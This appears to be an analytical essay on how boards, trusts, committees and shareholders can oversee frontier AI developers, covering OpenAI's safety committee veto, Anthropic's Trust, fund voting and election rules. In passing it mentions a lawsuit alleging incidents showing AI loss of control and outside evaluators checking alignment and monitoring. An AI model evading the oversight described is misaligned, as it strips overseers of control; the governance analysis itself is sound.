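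Testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, points towards the less flattering explanation. When lawyers asked him whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that the for-profit company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so his answer does not rule out oversight by the committee. Still, "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a charity whose most important power is to stop a release.

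### Foundations that own companies

Charitable foundations control several large Danish companies. In 2025 one of them, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, used its votes to replace most of the board of Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The foundation has about 28% of the company's shares but about 77% of the votes. Novo Nordisk had been losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly. In May it announced that its chief executive would leave, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, began attending board meetings as an observer.

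The board wanted to add directors with some new skills and keep most of its members, but the foundation wanted a much larger overhaul. On 21 October Novo Nordisk announced that its chair and six other directors would step down. Shareholders elected Sørensen as chair on 14 November.

Novo Nordisk's staff did not threaten to leave for Eli Lilly, and the company already had a new chief executive. Sørensen had run the company for 16 years, so he could take over at once. OpenAI's directors had none of these advantages in 2023. The foundation also wanted better sales, as did many other shareholders. It was asking the company to go faster, so this case shows that a charity can use an appointment power, but not that it can use one to slow a company down at great expense.

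In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that Danish foundation-owned companies borrowed less, survived longer and replaced their managers less often than other companies. Such patience could suit an AI developer, since it reduces the pressure to launch a model before it is ready. But a patient foundation could also wait too long to dismiss a bad chief executive.

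*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), by Henry Hansmann and Thomsen, is more relevant to OpenAI's problem. Using data on 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008, they measured the "managerial distance" between each company and its foundation, which is smaller when, for example, the same people sit on both boards. Companies performed better financially where the distance was greater. Their explanation is that a separate foundation board behaves more like an owner, judging the managers from outside instead of defending decisions its own members took part in.

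Nine of the eleven directors of OpenAI's Foundation also sit on the company's board, so the managerial distance between the two is small. The study measured profits, not safety, and its result may arise because better-run foundations choose to keep their distance. But its mechanism should apply at least as strongly to safety, because evidence of a safety problem is easier to explain away than a bad sales figure.

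### What makes an appointment power usable

Novo Nordisk's foundation could see the problem in public quarterly sales figures. No such figures exist for a developer's safety work. The responders who let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June had information that a director would have needed, and it would have been useful for about two weeks. Directors and trustees responsible for safety therefore need reports that reach them quickly and do not pass through the managers whose decisions they are judging.

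Outside evaluators could give Kolter's committee some of the information it needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI gave four organisations access to its internal models and systems in November 2026. One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. If METR sent its findings to the committee and management at the same time, the committee would no longer depend on employees for bad news.

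The committee also needs people with time to read the reports. A part-time director with a demanding main job might have one evening for a 200-page technical document. Two or three full-time staff who answered only to the committee could find weak tests in it and tell the members what to ask about them. Hiring them would cost almost nothing by OpenAI's standards, and it's hard to see a good reason not to.

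The power to replace directors is useful only if good replacements are available. Anthropic's Trust has often left places empty, both on the board and among its own trustees. If it wanted to remove three directors over an imminent launch, it would need three qualified people who had already agreed to serve, had no conflicts of interest and could read the board papers that week. Keeping a list of such people, revised every year, would make the Trust's threat to remove directors much more believable.

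The hardest requirement to meet is that the company can do without its chief executive. Suppose directors believe that their chief executive has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and that a careful successor would have a 1% chance. Dismissing the chief executive would cut the risk to 1% if the staff stayed. But if 90% of them followed the old chief executive to another company, and the risk moved with them in proportion, the total would fall only to 4.6%. Most of that risk would then be at a company where the directors had no votes.

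A group departure could be a serious problem at Anthropic. Its co-founders left OpenAI together after disagreements over its direction, so trustees would have to consider that they might do it again. Unvested shares and a shortage of computing power elsewhere would discourage some employees from following, but these deterrents depend on market conditions rather than the Trust's design.

A veto over a single release avoids most of these difficulties. The company doesn't have to replace anyone, employees keep their jobs and shares, and the chief executive can blame the committee for the delay. So OpenAI's committee probably has a more usable power than Anthropic's trustees, even though only the trustees can change the board. The committee's power would be more usable still if it clearly covered training and internal testing.

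### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a case in which managers wanted to go ahead, the directors or trustees responsible for safety did not, and outsiders could see who won. OpenAI could publish which models were affected by Kolter's two delays, how long each delay lasted, and what management had proposed before the committee intervened. A two-month delay to a flagship model against the chief executive's wishes would be strong evidence of control, while two short delays that everybody wanted would show very little.

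The dates of the decisions on the Astra models would also help show how much influence the committee had. If the committee received the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra and objected before Jain's team recommended withholding it, the committee deserves much of the credit. If it heard about the decision afterwards, its veto might still have influenced the safety team, but someone on that team would have to confirm this.

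At Anthropic, the equivalent evidence is the board's vote on the February 2026 rewrite, the trustees' advice, and any changes to the draft that followed. The company could release a summary without revealing anything useful to competitors. The case for the Trust would be weaker if Anthropic overruled an objection, and stronger if an objection saved another promise in the policy, even though the pause pledge was dropped.

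Anthropic's listing makes it more likely that disagreements between directors and the company will become public. Under SEC rules, a listed company generally must report a director's resignation within four business days. If the director left over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knew this, the company must also describe the disagreement. The rule doesn't cover trustees, who are not directors, so a trustee could resign in protest without Anthropic having to explain why. Anthropic could close this gap by promising to disclose trustees' resignations in the same way.

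Statistics are unlikely to settle the question, since there are fewer than ten leading developers and no two of their models pose quite the same risk. Court cases may provide better evidence. The public learned of the two delays because Kolter testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. California sued the company in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. If that case reaches the stage where each side must hand over documents, the committee's papers from May to September 2026 would be an obvious request.

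## Who votes the shares of small and indirect holders

Shareholders elect the whole board at Microsoft and have some say in filling three seats at Anthropic, but most people with money in these companies never vote. Some ignore the voting form their broker sends, and others own shares only through a fund that votes for them. A Microsoft director therefore depends more on the support of a few fund managers than on that of thousands of small savers.

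### How many holders vote

Broadridge distributes voting materials for more than 1,000 brokers and custodian banks, so it can see what percentage of their shares different groups of investors vote. Broadridge's *ProxyPulse* reports that in the 2025 season retail investors (people who invest for their own accounts) voted 28.0% of their shares, while institutions voted 76.6%. Retail investors owned 29% of the shares that Broadridge handled but, by these figures, cast about 13% of the votes.

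Institutional turnout was 83.0% in 2021 and has dropped every year since. Broadridge attributes this mainly to smaller institutions voting less, particularly at small companies, so turnout at a company the size of Microsoft has probably fallen by less. Retail turnout stayed close to 30% until 2025 and may have recovered a little since. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports, using Broadridge's data, that retail investors owned 6 billion more shares in the 2026 season than in the previous one and voted 2 billion more.

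The average quorum in 2026 was much higher, at 84%, according to Broadridge's *2026 Proxy Season Key Stats and Performance Ratings*. But a quorum includes many shares whose owners gave no instructions, because brokers can vote those shares on routine matters, such as approving the auditor, so they count as present for the whole meeting. At Microsoft's December 2025 meeting, about 85% of its 7.4 billion shares were present, but only about 70% voted on the directors.

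Brav, Cain and Zytnick (2021), in *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process*, studied who the retail voters are. Broadridge gave them anonymised records of 46 million American accounts, covering 17,937 shareholder meetings from 2015 to 2017. For each meeting, the records showed how many shares an account held, whether it voted, and how. They could not link accounts to people, so someone with accounts at two brokers counts twice.

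Retail investors voted 32% of their shares, but only 11% of accounts voted. Over three years, 7 million of the 46 million accounts voted at least once. Participation rose with wealth, from 3% in the smallest fifth of accounts, worth $588 on average, to 15% in the largest fifth, worth about $650,000 on average. Turnout was also higher at companies that had performed badly and in counties where more people vote in political elections. The link with political elections suggests some people vote out of habit or a sense of duty rather than for money.

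About 42% of the accounts that voted opposed management on at least one item. Holders of small stakes supported environmental and social proposals more often than institutions did, while holders of large stakes supported them less often. A proposal on AI safety may therefore lose some support when small accounts don't vote, though nobody knows whether the majority who don't vote would agree with the minority who do.

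### Why a small holder abstains

Brav and colleagues analyse turnout with a formula from political science:

*U* = *P* × *B* − *C* + *D*

Here *B* is what a voter gains if her side wins, *P* is the chance that her vote decides the result, *C* is the cost of voting, and *D* is any satisfaction she gets from voting itself. She votes if *U* is above zero.

Suppose a saver has $10,000 in Merrow AI, the invented company worth $400 billion. She owns 25 of its one billion shares. Two candidates are competing for a board seat, and the better one would raise Merrow's value by 1%, or $4 billion, which would add $100 to the value of her shares. Suppose also that the race is close, and the gap between the candidates is equally likely to be anywhere up to 31 million votes in either direction. Her 25 votes then have about a 1 in 2.5 million chance of deciding it, so the expected gain from voting is $100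 divided by 2.5 million, or less than a hundredth of a cent. If reading about the candidates takes $5 worth of her time, the financial gain doesn't justify it.

Her gain and her chance of deciding the race both grow with her stake, so a holder with 100 times as much money gets 10,000 times the expected benefit, which is still only about 40 cents. On these assumptions, a selfish investor who doesn't enjoy voting would need about $3.5 million in Merrow before voting was worth $5 of effort.

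A small shareholder has more reason to vote if she cares about people outside the company. Suppose the better candidate has a 1% chance of preventing a release that would do $20 billion of damage to the public, an expected benefit of $200 million. If the shareholder has a 1 in 2.5 million chance of deciding the election, the expected public benefit of her vote is $80, so voting looks worthwhile. Rational apathy, as Hart and colleagues call it, is therefore a good explanation for why small investors ignore questions about profit, but a weaker excuse for ignoring safety.

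She has much less reason to vote in a real election than in this one. She would have to know which candidate was safer, and there is usually only one candidate per seat. According to Broadridge, only 473 of the 22,797 directors who stood in the 2025 season, or about 2%, failed to win majority support.

### One share in an index fund

A teacher saves for retirement in Vanguard's S&P 500 fund, and her part of the fund corresponds to one Microsoft share. The fund owns that share, and the right to vote it passes from the central depository through a custodian bank to the fund. The teacher doesn't get a voting form, as she would if she had bought the share through a broker. Unless she has signed up for pass-through voting, Vanguard's voting team decides whether to vote the share for each director.

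The team that votes her share has many other votes to cast. According to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (2026), Vanguard voted on 190,710 proposals at 13,432 companies and held discussions with 1,336 of them. Vanguard would have been more likely to talk to Microsoft than to most of the others. But even when the company is a large AI developer, the person deciding how to vote on a safety committee's members may have had only a few hours to study them.

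In 2026 Vanguard split this work between two teams. Vanguard (2026) lists the funds that one team covers, including American index funds for particular sectors and investment styles. The other team presumably votes for the broad funds, such as the teacher's. If she also owned a technology sector fund, the two teams could vote her two indirect holdings of Microsoft in opposite directions. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore (2026) noted in *2026 Proxy Season Review* that boards now face "more fragmented voting influence", and a split like this adds to the fragmentation. The split may be healthy, since a director would have to persuade two groups of people, but both teams work for the same parent company and could easily reach the same answer every time.

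### How low turnout enlarges the largest managers' votes

Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street run most of the big American index funds. In *Big Three Power, and Why It Matters*, Bebchuk and Hirst (2022) estimated that at the end of 2021 the three together held 21.9% of the median S&P 500 company and cast 24.9% of the votes at S&P 500 annual meetings. Hart and colleagues' 2026 figures show about the same holdings but about 29% of the votes. The two research teams may have calculated these figures differently. If not, the three managers' share of the votes rose because other investors voted less.

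As American Affairs explains, the three managers gain from low turnout because they generally vote all their shares, while many other holders do not. A holder that owns a fraction *b* of a company's shares and votes them all casts *b*/*t* of the votes, where *t* is the fraction of all shares voted.

At Merrow, suppose the three managers own 22% of the shares. Retail investors own 29% and other institutions the remaining 49%. If retail and institutional turnout match Broadridge's 2025 averages, the result is:

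| Holder | Shares held | Shares voted | Part of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three largest managers | 220 million | 220 million | 35% |
| Other institutions | 490 million | 324 million | 52% |
| Retail investors | 290 million | 81 million | 13% |

Total turnout is 62.5%, so the three managers' 22% of the shares amounts to 35% of the votes cast. This is more than Hart and colleagues found at S&P 500 companies, probably because Broadridge's averages include many small companies where fewer institutions vote.

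Suppose Merrow has majority voting and one director faces opposition. If the three managers support her, she needs only 23% of the other votes cast to win a majority. If they oppose her, she needs 77%. With full turnout, she would need 36% or 64%. Each shareholder who doesn't vote slightly increases the managers' influence over the result.

The three managers often split on environmental and social resolutions, but they are more predictable on directors, because they all support the great majority.

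A much smaller block can also be influential if other shareholders follow it. In 2025, shareholders of Core Scientific, which owns data centres, rejected a takeover by CoreWeave, a supplier of computing power for AI. According to *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026), Two Seas Capital, which held 6.2% of the shares, campaigned against the deal because it thought the price was too low. Other investors could check that argument against the share price. A campaign about whether a model was safe to release would be harder to run, because the developer would hold most of the evidence.

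### Shares in a special-purpose vehicle

Before a developer lists on a stock exchange, small investors usually can't buy its shares directly. Some instead buy into a special-purpose vehicle, a company or partnership set up to hold a single investment. Investors in these vehicles have even less say than investors in an index fund.

Suppose 300 people put $200,000 each into an investment vehicle that buys one million shares in an AI developer. Each has an economic claim on about 3,333 shares, before fees, but the developer's stock ledger lists only the vehicle. The vehicle's manager casts all one million votes, even if the manager's own money paid for just 1% of the shares. The investors' rights depend on their agreement with the manager, which typically lets the manager vote without consulting them.

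Sometimes one private investment vehicle buys an interest in another that holds the shares. The manager of the vehicle that holds the shares then casts the vote, not the manager the investor knows. Mutual funds have had to disclose their votes since 2003, so an investor in a Vanguard fund can look up how Vanguard voted the fund's Microsoft shares. Private vehicles generally don't have to publish their votes, and their investors may never learn how they voted.

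The manager votes the shares unless it hands them over to the members, which it might do after a listing. The members could then vote them through their own brokers. At Anthropic, the founders can outvote any vehicle that owns Class A shares, and at OpenAI no vehicle can vote on appointing directors.

### What savers do with pass-through voting

Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street all offer pass-through voting to some investors in their funds. The investor picks a voting policy, and the manager votes her proportion of the fund's shares under that policy at every company. She can't choose to vote against a particular member of the Microsoft committee that oversees responsible AI. She can only pick a policy that might oppose that person.

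In 2022, BlackRock began letting large clients such as pension funds choose how their shares are voted, and in 2024 it opened a trial to individual investors in its biggest S&P 500 fund. By then, clients with roughly a quarter of the eligible assets had joined. Large clients often have staff who handle voting, so their participation is weak evidence of what ordinary savers would do. State Street lets investors in many of its index funds choose among voting policies written by Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a firm that advises investors on how to vote.

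Vanguard publishes the most useful figures on small savers. Vanguard (2026) reported that 507,000 investors had chosen a voting policy, up from 82,000 in 2025, and that their assets in the programme had grown from $9 billion to $151 billion. Vanguard had also opened the programme to many more funds, including its S&P 500 fund. By its figures, the share of eligible assets taking part hardly rose, from 3.4% in 2025 ($9 billion of $264 billion) to 3.8% in 2026 ($151 billion of about $4 trillion).

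The share of eligible investors choosing a voting policy appears to have risen. ThinkAdvisor (2025) reported that Vanguard's expansion would double the number of eligible investors to roughly 20 million, which would put take-up at about 2.5% in 2026, up from 0.8% the year before. Vanguard says signing up has also become easier, because since March 2026 investors have been able to choose a policy through ProxyVote.com, the site many already use to vote their own shares. But the choice may not apply to some brokerage accounts if Broadridge can't see which Vanguard funds they hold.

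Retirement plans add another intermediary, the plan sponsor, which is usually the employer. Nearly 80 sponsors have joined Vanguard's programme on behalf of more than one million workers, and the sponsors choose the voting policy. An AI developer could therefore choose how shares in its rivals are voted when its workers hold them through their retirement plan.

The policies that investors chose in 2026, weighted by the value of their holdings, were:

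| Policy | How it votes | Part of participating assets |
|---|---|---|
| Company Board-Aligned | As each company's board recommends | 38% |
| Fund policy | As Vanguard's own funds vote | 28% |
| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | Under an adviser's policy that puts financial returns first | 22% |
| Glass Lewis ESG | Under an adviser's policy on environmental, social and governance concerns | 12% |
| Mirror Voting | In proportion to other shareholders' votes | 1% |

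The most popular choice was to agree with the board. This may disappoint people who hope that giving savers a vote would make companies more careful, though the figures measure dollars rather than people. Choices also varied by age. Among investors with accounts at Vanguard itself, 38% of those under 30 chose the Glass Lewis policy, compared with 16% of those aged 62 to 80.

The programme can have changed very few results so far. If Vanguard's funds owned 9% of Microsoft and were all eligible, savers who chose a policy other than Vanguard's own would direct about 0.25% of Microsoft's shares, and those who chose the Glass Lewis policy about 0.04%. Vanguard plans to include all its American share index funds in 2027, and investors have already picked policies for another $120 billion in those funds. The effect will stay small unless take-up within each fund rises a lot.

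### Proxy advisers and standing instructions

A pension fund with shares in 3,000 companies can't study every director, so it may pay a proxy adviser to recommend how to vote. ISS and Glass Lewis are the largest advisers. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) shows that voting results differed sharply depending on what ISS recommended. ISS may not have caused these differences, because it tends to oppose directors whom many investors would oppose anyway. Brav and colleagues found that retail investors' votes followed ISS far less closely than institutions' votes did, which suggests that institutions either listen to ISS or share its priorities.

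The two firms have come under political pressure. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Protecting American Investors from Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors*, directing the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisors. Glass Lewis had already announced in October that from 2027 it would stop giving every client the same house recommendations and help clients follow their own policies. ISS said it would keep giving its advice to investors who want it.

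ISS still updates its standard policy each year after surveying investors and companies. Of the 253 responses to its 2026 survey, 112 came from companies and other non-investors, according to Mondaq's *ISS STOXX Governance Announces Results Of Annual Global Benchmark Policy Survey*. Among investors, 64% thought long service should count when judging a director's independence, while 74% of the others thought it should not. The new policy will apply to meetings from February 2027. An ISS rule against safety committee members who ignored a serious incident could affect more votes than any campaign aimed at small savers.

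Companies have also found a way to collect retail votes in support of their boards' recommendations. In September 2025, the SEC's staff told ExxonMobil in a letter that they would not object to its plan to let retail shareholders give standing voting instructions. A shareholder can tell the company once to vote her shares as the board recommends at every future meeting. She can cancel at any time or vote differently at a particular meeting, and the company must remind her of the arrangement every year.

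Standing voting instructions could help retail investors, who normally have to fill in a new form for every meeting and can't leave general instructions with a broker. But ExxonMobil's plan offers only one instruction, to vote as the board recommends. If Merrow copied it and the holders of a quarter of the unvoted retail shares signed up, the board would gain about 52 million votes, or nearly 8% of the new total. Those votes would go to the board's candidates, including a safety committee chair whom other investors wanted to remove. A fairer version would let small holders choose from several voting policies, as Vanguard does.

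### Votes on AI proposals and on directors

Shareholders rarely get to vote on anything related to AI safety. The Conference Board's *2026 Proxy Season* (2026) counted 24 AI-related shareholder proposals at Russell 3000 companies, up from 18 in 2025. Most evidence about investors' views therefore comes from a few proposals at the largest technology companies.

In 2025, Vanguard's funds supported none of the 241 environmental and social shareholder proposals they considered at American companies. Vanguard's *2025 Investment Stewardship Annual Report* covers the whole calendar year, including the spring meetings at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon and the December meeting at Microsoft. Unless Vanguard put some AI proposals in another category, it opposed all those raised at these meetings, apart from the votes that savers directed through its pass-through programme.

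At Microsoft, this probably had a noticeable effect on the 2025 proposal for a human rights report, which received 26.3% of the votes. If Vanguard's funds owned 9% of the company, they cast about 13% of the votes, and their support would have raised the total to about 39%. If all three managers opposed the proposal and together owned 22% of Microsoft, they cast about 31% of the votes, and the proposal would have passed with their support.

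Some AI proposals do better. In December 2024, a proposal that Microsoft report on how it obtains its AI training data won about 36% of the vote. Investors could see a direct financial risk there, since copyright owners were suing AI developers over their training data. It is harder to estimate what danger to the general public would cost Microsoft.

At Meta and Alphabet, the founders cast so many votes that the totals don't show how other investors voted. If a controlling shareholder casts a fraction *k* of the votes, all against a proposal, and the proposal receives a fraction *s* of the total, its support among other investors is *s*/(1 − *k*). For a director whom the controlling shareholder supports, the figure is (*s* − *k*)/(1 − *k*). If *k* is 60%, a proposal that receives 20% of the total and a director who receives 80% have each won half of the other investors' votes.

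This sum is an estimate, because companies with unequal shares do not have to publish results for each class. Investors have asked them to, but such proposals won only 17.3% support on average in 2026, according to *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (2026). Proposals to abolish the extra votes won 28.4%. It is odd that publishing the results got less support than changing who controls the company, though some investors may have thought they could calculate the results themselves. Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling shareholder, so their published results are already close to the views of outside investors.

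Investors gave directors average support of 91.8% in the 2025 season, slightly more than the year before, and Broadridge thinks some large investors had relaxed their voting policies. Vanguard's funds changed their policies again for 2026. Georgeson's *2026 Vanguard US Policy Updates* suggests that the funds may now take a simpler approach to directors and have more flexibility in judging them. That flexibility would let Vanguard oppose the chair of a safety committee after a serious failure, even without a written rule on AI, but it would also let Vanguard support the chair without explaining why.

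Even these limited votes may become rarer, because the SEC has proposed abolishing the federal right to put shareholder proposals on a company's ballot. The proposal was still drawing opposition in December 2026, when McRitchie (2026) published talking points in *Lobby Day* for people visiting Congress to argue against it. Without that right, investors unhappy with a developer's safety record would have to rely more on votes against directors.

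### Whether fund managers serve the savers they vote for

Some people think it's good that fund managers vote on behalf of savers who don't want to. The teacher will probably never read Microsoft's proxy statement, whereas Vanguard employs people to do it and can spread their pay over millions of customers. An index fund also can't sell its shares in a company its manager dislikes, so the manager should want the company to be well run for decades. Jack Bogle, Vanguard's founder, once called index funds "the best hope for corporate governance", according to Harvard Magazine's *Passive Corporate Governance*.

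Bebchuk and Hirst accept that large managers could supervise companies well but think they have poor incentives to do it. The manager pays for the supervision, while the savers get nearly all the benefit. Suppose a manager's funds hold $300 billion of Microsoft shares and charge savers 0.05% a year. If better supervision raised the value of those shares by 1%, savers would gain $3 billion, but the manager's fees would rise by only $1.5 million a year. Savers would gain if the manager spent $100 million to achieve this, but the manager would lose money.

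Bebchuk and Hirst also think managers have reasons to avoid annoying company executives. Companies choose who manages their employees' retirement plans, so a manager that often opposed executives could lose business. It might also provoke politicians who already think three firms have too much power. BlackRock is Microsoft's partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. The partnership would be a reason to check whether BlackRock votes differently at Microsoft, but it does not show that BlackRock does.

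Several scholars, including Jill Fisch, Assaf Hamdani and Steven Davidoff Solomon, have a more favourable view of the big managers. Managers and some academics argue that good supervision of companies helps to attract customers, and that firms with such large holdings gain a lot from it. Vanguard can also point out that its funds own it, so no outside owners profit when it spends less on supervision. These arguments are reasonable, but the one about attracting customers is weak for index funds. Two funds that track the S&P 500 hold the same shares, so if Vanguard improves Microsoft, BlackRock's customers benefit just as much.

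The choices Vanguard's savers made in 2026 give the managers' position some support. Two thirds of the participating money went to the board-aligned policy or to Vanguard's own, so those investors were mostly content to defer to the board or to Vanguard. But they had chosen to take part, and richer investors counted for more. An investor assembly, or even a well-designed survey of randomly chosen savers, would give a better idea of what the 97% who did not take part want.

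High support for directors does not settle the argument either. Most directors are adequate, so a competent manager would support most of them, and so would a timid one. Their votes should differ when a director has clearly failed and opposing her would hurt the manager's own interests. Researchers could compare a manager's votes at companies whose retirement plans it runs with its votes at similar companies that are not its customers. If it was more lenient with its customers' directors after similar failures, Bebchuk and Hirst would have a strong case.

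The best test of how fund managers vote on AI safety would be an election of safety committee members after a serious failure that outsiders had documented and investors could judge for themselves. The developer would need to be listed, with a real safety committee and one vote per share. If a big manager voted against the members who had ignored warnings, and explained why, savers would have some reason to trust it with their votes. Microsoft's election on 8 December 2026 may provide a little evidence, because funds' votes will appear in disclosures due by the end of August 2027.

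## What plurality rules and separate share classes do to an election

The head of a safety committee could stay on the board even if most shareholders voted against her. The outcome depends on how the company counts votes against an unopposed candidate, and on whether ordinary shareholders can vote on that seat.

### An unopposed candidate with 60% withheld

Suppose the chair of the safety committee at Merrow AI, an invented company, ignored warnings about a model and is now running unopposed for re-election. The company has one billion shares, and the holders of 700 million take part in the election. Holders of 280 million shares support her, and holders of 420 million, or 60% of the 700 million, withhold their votes.

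Under plurality voting, she wins a new term because no other candidate has any votes. Her opponents could try to remove her instead, but that would require a majority of all one billion shares, and they have only 420 million votes.

Under majority voting, her opponents mark "against" and she loses. A new candidate who lost would not join the board. But she is already a director and the meeting chose no successor, so the loss does not automatically remove her, and she can go on chairing the committee. This holdover rule exists so that a company still has people to run it if its whole board loses an election.

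Companies with majority voting therefore usually add a resignation policy. Merrow's chair would have promised to resign if she lost, and the other six directors would decide, often within 90 days, whether to accept. They can refuse, perhaps because she is the only director who understands the company's tests, or because they ignored the same warnings she did. She would then stay on as a holdover, and the board could nominate her again the next year. If they accept, the six directors, rather than the shareholders who voted her out, normally choose her replacement.

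A weaker version, which the drug company Pfizer adopted in 2005, keeps plurality voting but requires a director with more votes withheld than in favour to offer her resignation. Legally she has won, so if the board refuses the offer, she serves a full new term. Axcelis Technologies, which makes equipment for chip factories, had such a policy in 2008, when three of its directors failed to win majority support. All three offered to resign, and the board kept them. A pension fund that owned shares asked to see the company's records on the decision. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against the fund in 2010 because the fund had not shown a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing.

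Microsoft's rule gives its board less discretion, because a sitting director who loses can stay for at most 90 days after the company determines the result.

The board's power to refuse a resignation can protect good directors as well as bad ones. If 60% of Merrow's voters had opposed the chair because she delayed a profitable model, a board that agreed with her could have kept her. A fixed deadline like Microsoft's would have forced her out whatever the reason for the vote.

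### Whether majority voting changes who serves

Shareholder activists took up majority voting partly because the SEC had dropped a 2003 proposal that would have let some shareholders put their own candidates on a company's ballot. Many large companies agreed to majority voting over the next decade.

Choi, Fisch and colleagues (2016), in *Does Majority Voting Improve Board Accountability?*, studied uncontested elections from 2007 to 2013. Directors rarely failed to win majority support under plurality or majority voting, and they failed even less often at companies with majority voting. Those who did fail were unlikely to leave the board.

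At first sight the reform seems to have achieved nothing, but a rule that frightens directors into listening to shareholders would also produce few defeats. Choi and colleagues tested four explanations and found partial support for each:

- Companies that already listened to shareholders were more likely to adopt the rule.
- Directors behaved better because they could lose.
- Companies campaigned harder for votes when a director was in danger.
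- Shareholders hesitated to oppose a director when their votes could have real consequences.

The early adopters of majority voting had already been more responsive to shareholders, and they changed little after adopting it. Later adopters had not been unusually responsive, but became more so afterwards. Choi and colleagues suggest that reformers began with the companies that needed the reform least, then used its popularity to put pressure on the rest.

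The result for late adopters is the best evidence that the rule matters. It isn't conclusive, because a company that gives in to pressure on voting rules may also be giving in on other things. The study measured responsiveness to shareholders, which at an AI developer could mean listening to demands for faster releases.

Withheld votes can hurt a director even when they have no legal effect. In March 2004, holders of more than 40% of the voted shares at Disney withheld their support from Michael Eisner, who was both chair and chief executive. He kept his seat under plurality voting, but the board removed him as chair on the evening of the vote. *The Power of Shareholder Votes* (Aggarwal, Dahiya and Prabhala, 2019) found that directors who faced heavy opposition in uncontested elections were more likely to leave the board, and that those who stayed were more likely to move to less prominent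 positions. If a director responsible for safety lost a committee chair, that could matter nearly as much as losing the board seat.

### Counting rules at five developers

Delaware, Texas and Washington all make plurality the default rule, and all let a company choose another, as Microsoft has for uncontested elections.

| Company | Default rule where it is incorporated | Holders with special voting power |
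|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Plurality (Delaware) | The Trust for the Class T seats, Founder LLC for the others |
| SpaceX | Plurality (Texas) | Elon Musk, through supervoting shares |
| Meta | Plurality (Delaware) | Mark Zuckerberg, with more than half of the votes |
| Alphabet | Plurality (Delaware) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with slightly more than half between them |
| Microsoft | Plurality (Washington), replaced by majority voting | None |

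Keeping or replacing the default makes little difference if one holder has more than half of the votes. At Meta, for example, a candidate whom Zuckerberg supports would get more votes for than against even if every other shareholder voted against. The same is true at SpaceX as long as Musk's shares carry a majority of the votes.

The voting rule could matter at Alphabet if the founders disagreed. Suppose Page and Brin each had 26% of the votes, and Page supported the only candidate for a seat while Brin opposed that candidate. The holders of the other 48% would decide the outcome under majority voting, but under plurality voting Page's votes alone would be enough to elect the candidate.

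A campaign for majority voting is therefore most useful at a company like Microsoft, which already has it. Investors who want the same influence at Meta would have to change the share structure first, and Zuckerberg can block that.

### Contested elections and the universal proxy card

Shareholders can avoid an uncontested election by nominating another candidate. This became somewhat easier in September 2022, when the SEC's universal proxy card rule took effect. Before then, the company and the challenger each sent out a card listing their own candidates. A shareholder voting by proxy generally had to choose one card, and could mix candidates freely only by attending the meeting.

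Both sides' proxy cards must now list every candidate, so a shareholder can keep six of Merrow's sitting directors and replace only the safety chair. The challenger must still solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power, but putting most of the materials online keeps the cost down. Lawyers, advisers and a public campaign cost far more.

Companies with majority voting usually switch to plurality voting for contested elections because plurality voting always fills the seats, but it can elect a candidate whom most shareholders oppose.

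Suppose one rival runs against Merrow's seven sitting directors, and the same 700 million shares are voted. Each share can support up to seven candidates. The holders of 280 million shares vote for all seven sitting directors. The holders of the other 420 million vote for the rival and every sitting director except the safety chair. The rival beats the chair by 420 million votes to 280 million and replaces her on the board.

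Now suppose two investors each nominate a candidate, one a machine learning researcher and the other a computer security expert. The chair's opponents still control 420 million shares, but they split their last vote between the two candidates.

| Candidate | Votes | Part of shares voted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six other sitting directors | 700 million | 100% | Elected |
| Safety committee chair | 280 million | 40% | Elected |
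| Machine learning researcher | 231 million | 33% | Not elected |
| Security expert | 189 million | 27% | Not elected |

The chair keeps her seat although 60% of the voters wanted her gone. Her opponents could prevent this by voting for both rivals, with different voters leaving out different members of the six popular directors. Those six would still have enough votes to keep their seats, and at least one rival would beat the chair. But thousands of shareholders can't easily coordinate that, and if too many left out the same popular director, that director could lose. It would be simpler for one of the rivals to withdraw.

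The sitting board avoids splitting its supporters' votes because it nominates exactly as many candidates as there are seats. Investors unhappy with a developer's safety record are more likely to split theirs, since they may agree that the committee has failed but disagree about whether it needs a scientist, a security expert or a former regulator.

### Elections in a class with one share

Supervoting shares give their holder more weight in an election open to all shareholders. A separate share class can have the sole right to fill certain seats, so ordinary shareholders don't vote on them.

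If a share class has only one share, whoever votes that share picks the winner, whether the company uses plurality or majority voting. The people who control the share choose the candidate by their own rules, and the company's shareholders may never learn how they voted.

At Anthropic, the trustees cast the Class T share's vote as a unit, according to Head Topics. A director whom the trustees approved by three votes to two would therefore take office with the same single vote as one whom they all supported. If the trustees decide by simple majority of those in office, the number needed depends on how many places are full:

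| Trustees in office | Votes needed | Possible deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Five | Three | Only if someone abstains |
| Four, as after Christopher Stubbs joined in October 2026 | Three | Two against two |
| Three, as in August 2026 | Two | Only if someone abstains |

When the Trust had three members, two of them could have chosen the directors for every Class T seat that the Trust fills alone. Filling the fifth place now would not increase the number of members needed to choose a director, but it would make a tie less likely.

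Trustees also have a personal stake in their disagreements. Weinberg and Pau reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and often attend Anthropic's board meetings. Because their terms last only one year, a trustee who often opposed the others over directors might worry about losing the post and its income. Longer, non-renewable terms would reduce this worry.

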